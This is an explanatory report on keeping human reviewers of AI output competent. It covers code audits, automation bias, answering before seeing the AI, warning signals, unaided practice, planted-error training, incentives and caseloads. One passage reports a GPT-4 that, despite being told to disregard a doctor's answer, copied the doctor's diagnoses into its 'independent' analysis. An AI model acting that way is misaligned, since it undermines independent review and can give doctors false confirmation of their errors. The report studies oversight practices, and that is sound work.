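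People might cram for an audit. Short notice makes this harder, and follow-up questions can expose rehearsed answers. But AI can explain a large body of code quickly, so a few days may be enough to learn a good deal. Cramming would usefully teach the team about that one contribution, but the company would learn nothing about the many others it had not audited. For this reason, Bodkin and colleagues tell auditors to look for records showing what the team understood at the time. AI may have written those records, so the answer to a late follow-up question is probably better evidence than they are.

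The opposite mistake is also possible. Someone who understood a system when they approved it in March may have forgotten the details by June and would then look much like someone who never understood it.

Auditors may mistake fluency for understanding. A confident speaker can describe a design well without knowing how it fails, as in the fictional case with the unfinished run, while an anxious expert or one working in a second language may sound unsure. Bodkin and colleagues ask auditors to allow for this and to check their own understanding by repeating answers back. Predictions and planted errors reduce the problem further because they have answers that do not depend on how well someone speaks. Fluency can also mislead the decision-maker. One member of Barrett's team warned that a good argument can make people feel they understand it before they do.

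An audit could also turn staff into scapegoats. If managers give a team ten times as much AI-written code to approve and no extra time, the team may fail because of that workload. Bodkin and colleagues would forbid managers from disciplining staff or giving them poor performance reviews because of an audit, and would make an executive responsible for fixing a failure. That protects staff formally, but their coworkers will still know whose project delayed the release. Auditors could make the rule more credible by reporting how much work each team had to approve and how long it had.

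Keeping the auditors independent may be the hardest problem. An internal auditor may face pressure not to delay a release, and an external one may depend on the company for fees or access. Bodkin and colleagues favour outside auditors whom the company does not choose. A review board would oversee these auditors, and the law would eventually require them. Few people have the necessary expertise but no ties to the companies.

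Auditors would also use AI to get through the material, and could approve a team's explanation because an AI summary agreed with it. The proposal requires them to justify each grade from their own understanding, but includes no direct test of whether they can. A review board could test this by giving auditors a recorded meeting in which a team member confidently says something false about the code, to see whether they notice.

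## Practices meant to keep reviewers competent

A hospital or firm that finds its reviewers missing errors can try several remedies. Researchers have tested some in experiments, while others rest mainly on expert advice.

| Practice | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | Tested, with mixed results | Extra time, and users dislike it |
| AI that compares its reasoning with the reviewer's | Tested on written cases | The AI may repeat the reviewer's mistakes |
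| Warnings about doubtful advice | Tested on written cases | A false all-clear may make reviewers less careful |
| Scheduled work without AI | Recommended | Patients may lose the benefit of the AI |
| Practice on known errors, with feedback | Recommended, with indirect evidence | Experts have to prepare the cases |
| Rewards for accuracy | Tested on logic puzzles | Money and record-keeping |
| Limits on caseload | Recommended, with indirect evidence | More staff |

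Most of the tests lasted a single session, so they can show that a practice improves decisions that day, but not that it keeps people competent for years.

### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

The argument for judgement before reveal is that a reviewer who reads the machine's verdict first is no longer an independent check on it. Ghanem expresses this with a formula for the share of cases in which an error gets past both machine and reviewer:

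escaped errors = average machine error rate × average reviewer miss rate + covariance

The covariance measures how much the machine's errors and the reviewer's misses tend to fall on the same cases. Suppose half of all cases are easy and half are hard, and the machine is wrong on 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones. A reviewer working independently would miss 10% of its errors on easy cases and 30% on hard ones. Multiplying the average rates, 10% and 20%, gives 20 missed errors per 1,000 cases, but the correct figure is 28 because the machine and the reviewer both do worse on hard cases. If reviewers see the machine's answer first and defer so often that they miss half its errors, the figure rises to 50. Having reviewers answer first could reduce it to 28, but not to 20, because they would still miss more errors on the hard cases.

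Paige Prostate, which the FDA authorised in 2021, is software that pathologists use on digital slides of prostate biopsies. According to its record in AccessGUDID, an official US device database, it is intended to provide its result after the pathologist's "initial diagnostic review". If the software detects suspicious tissue, it marks the one location most likely to contain cancer, and the pathologist looks there again.

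The FDA describes a study in which 16 pathologists assessed 527 slides, 171 of them showing cancer, once without Paige's prostate cancer detection software and once with it. MobiHealthNews' *Paige receives FDA De Novo clearance for AI to detect prostate cancer* reports that detection rose from 89.5% to 96.8%. That is about 12 more cancer slides per pathologist, and the software did not affect how they read benign slides.

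No group saw the software's mark before reading the slide, so the study cannot show how much the order helped. The form of the advice may also matter, since a mark shows the pathologist where to look without proposing a diagnosis. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical or police help to people in mental health crises. They chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men when a biased AI recommended what to do, but their decisions stayed as unbiased as they had been without AI when it only gave a descriptive flag.

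A busy pathologist could also skim the slide the first time, expecting the software to catch anything important. A hospital could look for this by recording pathologists' first answers and checking whether their accuracy falls over time.

### Cognitive forcing

Having reviewers make their own judgement before they see the AI's advice is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. Other designs delay the advice or ask a question about it. Bucinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three cognitive forcing designs in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants who used them accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who simply saw the AI's advice with an explanation.

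They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The benefit was larger for people with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy mental effort. A researcher interviewed in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in medicine and law to tolerate the inconvenience better than consumers, who usually abandon tools that demand effort. That is plausible, but professionals with heavy workloads, such as a radiologist with 80 scans waiting, may be no more patient than consumers.

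Later results have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. They failed especially among people with a low need for cognition. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give to language models, notes that some research found forcing made automation bias worse.

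Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's advice has had mixed results too. In the Milan mammogram study, radiologists who had committed to a correct reading still abandoned it in about a third of the altered cases. *Judge first, then ask* describes a reanalysis of existing data in which people who answered first rejected the AI's wrong advice less often than people who received the advice without answering first. Those who answered first still did better overall, because the AI was right about three-quarters of the time and they adopted its correct answers more often. A hospital that introduced the practice to catch more of the AI's errors could therefore catch a smaller share of them, even if its average accuracy improved.

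The question reviewers are asked also matters. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews, with a plan and a draft produced by GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Before giving final feedback, one group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan, and another had to say how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

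The people asked about assumptions missed the fewest planted errors and those asked what-if questions missed the most, a statistically significant difference. But neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment does not establish that either kind of question helps. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions questions, and they may be right to prefer them to the what-if questions. Only 45 people finished in the assumptions group, compared with 60 in the control group, so some less patient participants may have dropped out.

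Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, even though the group that used them missed the most errors. What-if questions can be a good test of whether someone understands a system, but asking them does not teach a person how it works. An organisation that chose its review screen by surveying its staff could easily pick one with which reviewers miss more errors.

If forcing works mainly for people who already like to think hard, the reviewers who need it most may benefit least. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* explores adapting support to each person, and treats need for cognition as one of the main differences between people.

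### An AI that compares its reasoning with the doctor's

Unlike a fixed on-screen question, a language model can respond to what a particular doctor wrote, pointing out a diagnosis the doctor left out or a test result that doesn't fit. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, including Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, tested a version of GPT-4 instructed to do this (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 2026).

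The trial included 70 US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, who worked through up to six written cases in an hour. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and next steps. The researchers randomly assigned sessions so that the doctor either saw the AI's analysis first or answered first using ordinary references. Doctors who answered first then pasted the case and their answer into the AI and could revise. In both orders, the AI could produce a table showing where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis, and the doctor could discuss it.

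| | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Doctors with ordinary references only | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Seeing the AI first and answering first both led to higher scores than using ordinary references. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was large enough to detect only gaps of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

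The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who later consulted the AI. No group reconsidered the cases without AI, so some of the rise to 82% could come from the second look itself. The AI also made some answers worse. On the final diagnosis and next steps, scores rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

An earlier trial with the same cases found no significant benefit from giving doctors ordinary GPT-4. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to their custom instructions, because the AI's score on its own had hardly changed. But their doctors were also more used to AI. In their trial, 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier one.

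Having doctors answer before they see the AI's recommendation protects their independence, but the AI can be influenced if it receives their answer first. Everett and colleagues compared 58 cases and found that the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had already received the doctor's answer, and 3% of the time when it had not. The AI was sometimes influenced even though it had been instructed to disregard the doctor's answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes the same problem in simulated conversations.

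A doctor who misses a blood clot might then take the AI's agreement as confirmation, when the AI has partly repeated the doctor's own list. As a simple fix, the software could send the AI only the case, store its analysis, and compare the two answers after the doctor has finished. Telling the AI to ignore what the doctor wrote is a weaker safeguard than not sending it.

The doctors who answered first spent an average of 688 seconds on each case, and those who saw the AI first spent 631. When the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%. That would add about half an hour a day for a doctor with 20 such cases.

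The researchers did not plant errors, so a doctor could score well by adopting the AI's answers. One doctor caught a mistake where the AI had mislabeled a patient's temperature of 99.6°F as a fever. Doctors using the AI did no better than the AI alone, so the trial gives little evidence that their review improved on the AI's work in these written cases.

### Warnings about doubtful advice

Reviewers can't examine every recommendation equally closely, so a warning that pointed them to the weakest ones would be valuable. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six written cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, and planted serious errors in three of them.

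Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others first read how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, then saw an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The researchers produced the ratings by averaging the assessments of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

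This is one of the more promising results, because half the advice was wrong and the physicians had already had training. But the two parts of the warning always came together, so we can't tell from the trial which one helped. The lights also come from AI models. If all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light will be green for a wrong answer, and the physician may check it less carefully than with no light. Seeded tests could measure this if they included errors that the warning system had missed.

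Warnings help reviewers decide where to look, but they do little for a reviewer who looks in the right place and can't tell what is wrong.

### Scheduled work without AI

The obvious way to keep that ability is to practise the task itself. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, both in training and on ordinary flights. Simulator results from Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots need to practise more than hand-flying, since the pilots tested steered well but lost track of where they were. The equivalent for a radiologist would be to make the whole diagnosis unaided, including deciding which earlier films to compare, rather than only finding the suspicious spot.

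Medical bodies have begun to give similar advice. The European Society for Organ Transplantation's position paper, *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026), recommends periodic "AI-off" practice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an editorial that urges ultrasound training programmes to preserve unaided scanning. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills.

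None of these recommendations comes with a trial showing how often people should practise. Working without AI may also not be enough, because if AI caused the fall in doctors' unaided detection rate in the Polish colonoscopy study, their regular work without it did not prevent that fall. Practice may need feedback, or doctors may need to treat it as practice rather than as ordinary work with the software off.

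Patients may also get worse care on days when the software is off, especially the patients of inexperienced doctors, who need unaided practice most. The Norwegian results from Pedersen and colleagues suggest that if inexperienced doctors turned the software off for 100 patients, they would find a polyp of 5 millimetres or more in about eight fewer of them. The software made no clear difference for experienced doctors, so their patients would probably lose little.

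A hospital also cannot assume that beginners learn the task by doing it with AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* reviewed randomised trials and found that trainees detected more adenomas with AI, but none of the trials tested them afterwards without it.

Simulation avoids the risk to patients. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees used a surgical robot to stitch wounds in kidneys outside the body. Some saw an AI display of the path an expert's instruments would take. These trainees stayed ahead of the others in three sessions without guidance, and they did better on six key measures at the final assessment. This suggests that AI can teach a skill that remains when the AI is off, at least over a short course. It doesn't show that simulation keeps an experienced doctor's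 skills from fading, and stitching, unlike reviewing a diagnosis, is mostly a physical skill.

For diagnoses from images, doctors can practise on real patients without withholding the AI. The radiologist reads the scan unaided, records a diagnosis and the reasons for it, and then sees the AI's result before signing, so the patient benefits from both. In a colonoscopy, the doctor has to act during the examination, but a colleague could watch the AI's display and speak up before the doctor withdrew the camera past a missed growth. None of the studies above tried this, and it would take a second person's time.

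### Practice on known errors

Practising without AI keeps reviewers able to find the right answer, but they may need separate practice at catching wrong answers that look convincing. For example, a trainer could show a radiologist a breast scan that the software had wrongly cleared, ask for a decision, and then point out the missed tumour and explain why the software had failed. The next case would contain the same kind of failure in a breast that looks different.

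*Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* recommends training doctors in AI's capabilities, weaknesses and typical errors. But teaching them about errors may not be enough. Flawed ChatGPT advice misled the physicians in Pakistan even though they had trained in using AI.

Practice with feedback on results looks more promising. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers fixed more silent defects after seeing how their first solutions had performed, though the feedback may not have been the only reason.

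Training on errors can teach reviewers to distrust every recommendation. The training set therefore needs plenty of correct recommendations, and the feedback should cover those that the reviewer wrongly rejected. Trainers would also have to replace cases when a new version of the software made different mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues propose giving reviewers a break, a change of task or more training when they miss planted errors. But managers could also use the test scores to punish reviewers, and reviewers who fear punishment may reject more recommendations to protect themselves.

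### Rewards, accountability and caseloads

Some trained reviewers can do the task but have little reason to make the effort. Shimabukuro (2026) describes research from the University of Pennsylvania that tested whether money would change this. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, the research consisted of three experiments with 1,372 people, who solved logic puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong.

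Financial incentives raised the share of faulty AI answers that people overrode from 20.0% to 42.3%. So some people had been able to reject faulty answers but had not made the effort. Even with incentives and feedback, accuracy was 44 percentage points lower when the AI was wrong than when it was right. Part of that gap arose because correct answers helped people, but people also accepted more than half of the faulty ones. People who trusted AI more were less likely to override it.

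Paying people for accuracy is easy when the task is a logic puzzle, because the answer is known within minutes. A hospital may not learn for a year whether a doctor was right to reject a recommendation, so it could pay only for accuracy on planted cases, whose correct answers it already knows. Researchers at Clemson University have registered a trial of penalties for wrong answers, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (2026), but the task is counting objects, and the registration includes no results yet.

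Holding people accountable for a decision can affect them differently from paying them for it. A doctor who will have to explain an approval to colleagues may look for better grounds, or may follow the machine because that is easier to defend. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person approving an output should not benefit from it, and that employers should stop rewarding volume. Cigna's monthly speed scorecards encouraged careless review.

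Rewards can't help reviewers who don't have enough time. Suppose a hospital's software produces 300 recommendations a day and each takes six minutes to check. Five reviewers working six hours each can check them all. Three reviewers would have only 3.6 minutes per recommendation, so they would have to skip something.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and shared shifts. US rules already limit a person screening cervical smears to 100 slides in 24 hours. The air traffic experiments provide indirect evidence for caseload limits, since controllers accepted more of the advice in busy traffic than in quiet traffic. But all of that advice was workable, so the experiments do not show that a lighter load would have helped controllers catch errors. A limit can fail if reviewers spend the extra time on other work, or if recommendations above the limit go through without review.

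### Which skills are worth keeping

All these practices take time, and a hospital can't use them to preserve every skill its staff ever had. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026, November) reported that two doctors at Newsweek's AI Health Summit in New York disagreed about how worrying that is.

Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, said clinicians already depend so much on technology that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable." He wanted hospitals to work out which skills doctors need to keep and how to train the next generation.

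Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, once worried that younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, "they don't need to open the belly", because newer techniques can deal with many of those complications. He expects medicine to find similar solutions for AI if people work towards them.

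Chehade's example shows that a lost skill may never be missed, but surgeons managed without open surgery because the new techniques could handle emergencies too. Before they could, a patient with a bad complication still needed someone who could operate the old way. His argument also covers only "many" complications, so a hospital has to plan for the rest. It could keep a few surgeons who can still do open surgery, without requiring everyone to practise it.

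Doctors use their ability to read scans unaided to check whether the AI is right, as well as in emergencies. A surgeon who can't perform open surgery can still judge how a keyhole operation is going, but a radiologist who can't recognise a tumour has little basis for rejecting the software's negative result. Reading scans unaided would matter less too if a separate system could reliably check the software.

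Other skills are easier to give up. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, an opinion paper, predicts that AI will take over repetitive work such as documentation, billing and scheduling. A doctor who forgets a billing code can look it up, and the delay harms nobody. Giving up note-writing is less clear-cut, because a doctor may notice while writing that the symptoms don't fit together.

A hospital deciding whether to preserve a skill could ask how soon someone would need it after the AI failed, and whether anyone else could step in. It should also ask whether reviewers routinely use the skill to check the AI. If the skill wouldn't be needed quickly, someone else could step in, and reviewers don't routinely use it for checking, it probably doesn't deserve scarce practice time, even if older doctors are proud of it.

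### Dividing a fixed number of hours

Suppose ten reviewers have a total of 1,000 hours in a quarter, and an ordinary review takes six minutes. If they do nothing else, they can review 10,000 recommendations. The hospital might instead divide the time as follows.

| Activity | Hours | Real recommendations reviewed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary review, 6 minutes each | 880 | 8,800 |
| Unaided answer, then comparison with the AI, 12 minutes each | 80 | 400 |
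| 200 fictional cases with planted errors, 6 minutes each | 20 | 0 |
| Feedback on the planted errors and unaided answers | 20 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **9,200** |

Each reviewer would work 40 cases unaided, or about three a week, see 20 planted errors, and get two hours of feedback. The unaided cases are real, so the hospital would still get 400 decisions while the reviewers practice. Experts outside the team would need extra time to prepare the fictional cases.

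The plan leaves 800 recommendations without review. The hospital could pay for another 80 hours to cover them, or skip the 800 in which a mistake would do the least harm. If it skips 800 at random instead, better reviewing of the rest has to offset the mistakes missed in those 800.

If the AI is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers now catch half its errors, they stop 100 of the 200 errors in 10,000 recommendations under the old arrangement. Under the new one, they see only 184 of those errors, so they have to catch 54.3% of them to stop the same 100. They stop 110 if practice raises the catch rate to 60%, but only 92, eight fewer than before, if it has no effect.

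The comparison changes if reviewers' skills would fade without practice. Suppose their catch rate would fall from 50% to 40%. They would then stop 80 errors, and a practice plan that just held the rate at 50% would stop 12 more. Under these assumptions, practice increases the total number of errors stopped if the catch rate would otherwise have dropped below 46%.

The hospital would struggle to tell which of these was happening. With 200 planted errors per quarter, the quarter-to-quarter change has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, far more than the four-point rise needed to break even. Comparing one full year with the next cuts the margin to about five points. Managers would therefore have to commit to the plan for a long time before they knew whether it worked, or pool their results with other hospitals.

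The hospital could adjust the split sooner if a problem were large. If results showed that reviewers were mostly deferring to the AI, the hospital could have them answer before seeing the AI's recommendation on more of their ordinary cases. If reviewers lacked the skill, it should spend more of the hours on teaching, because unaided practice may only repeat the same mistakes.
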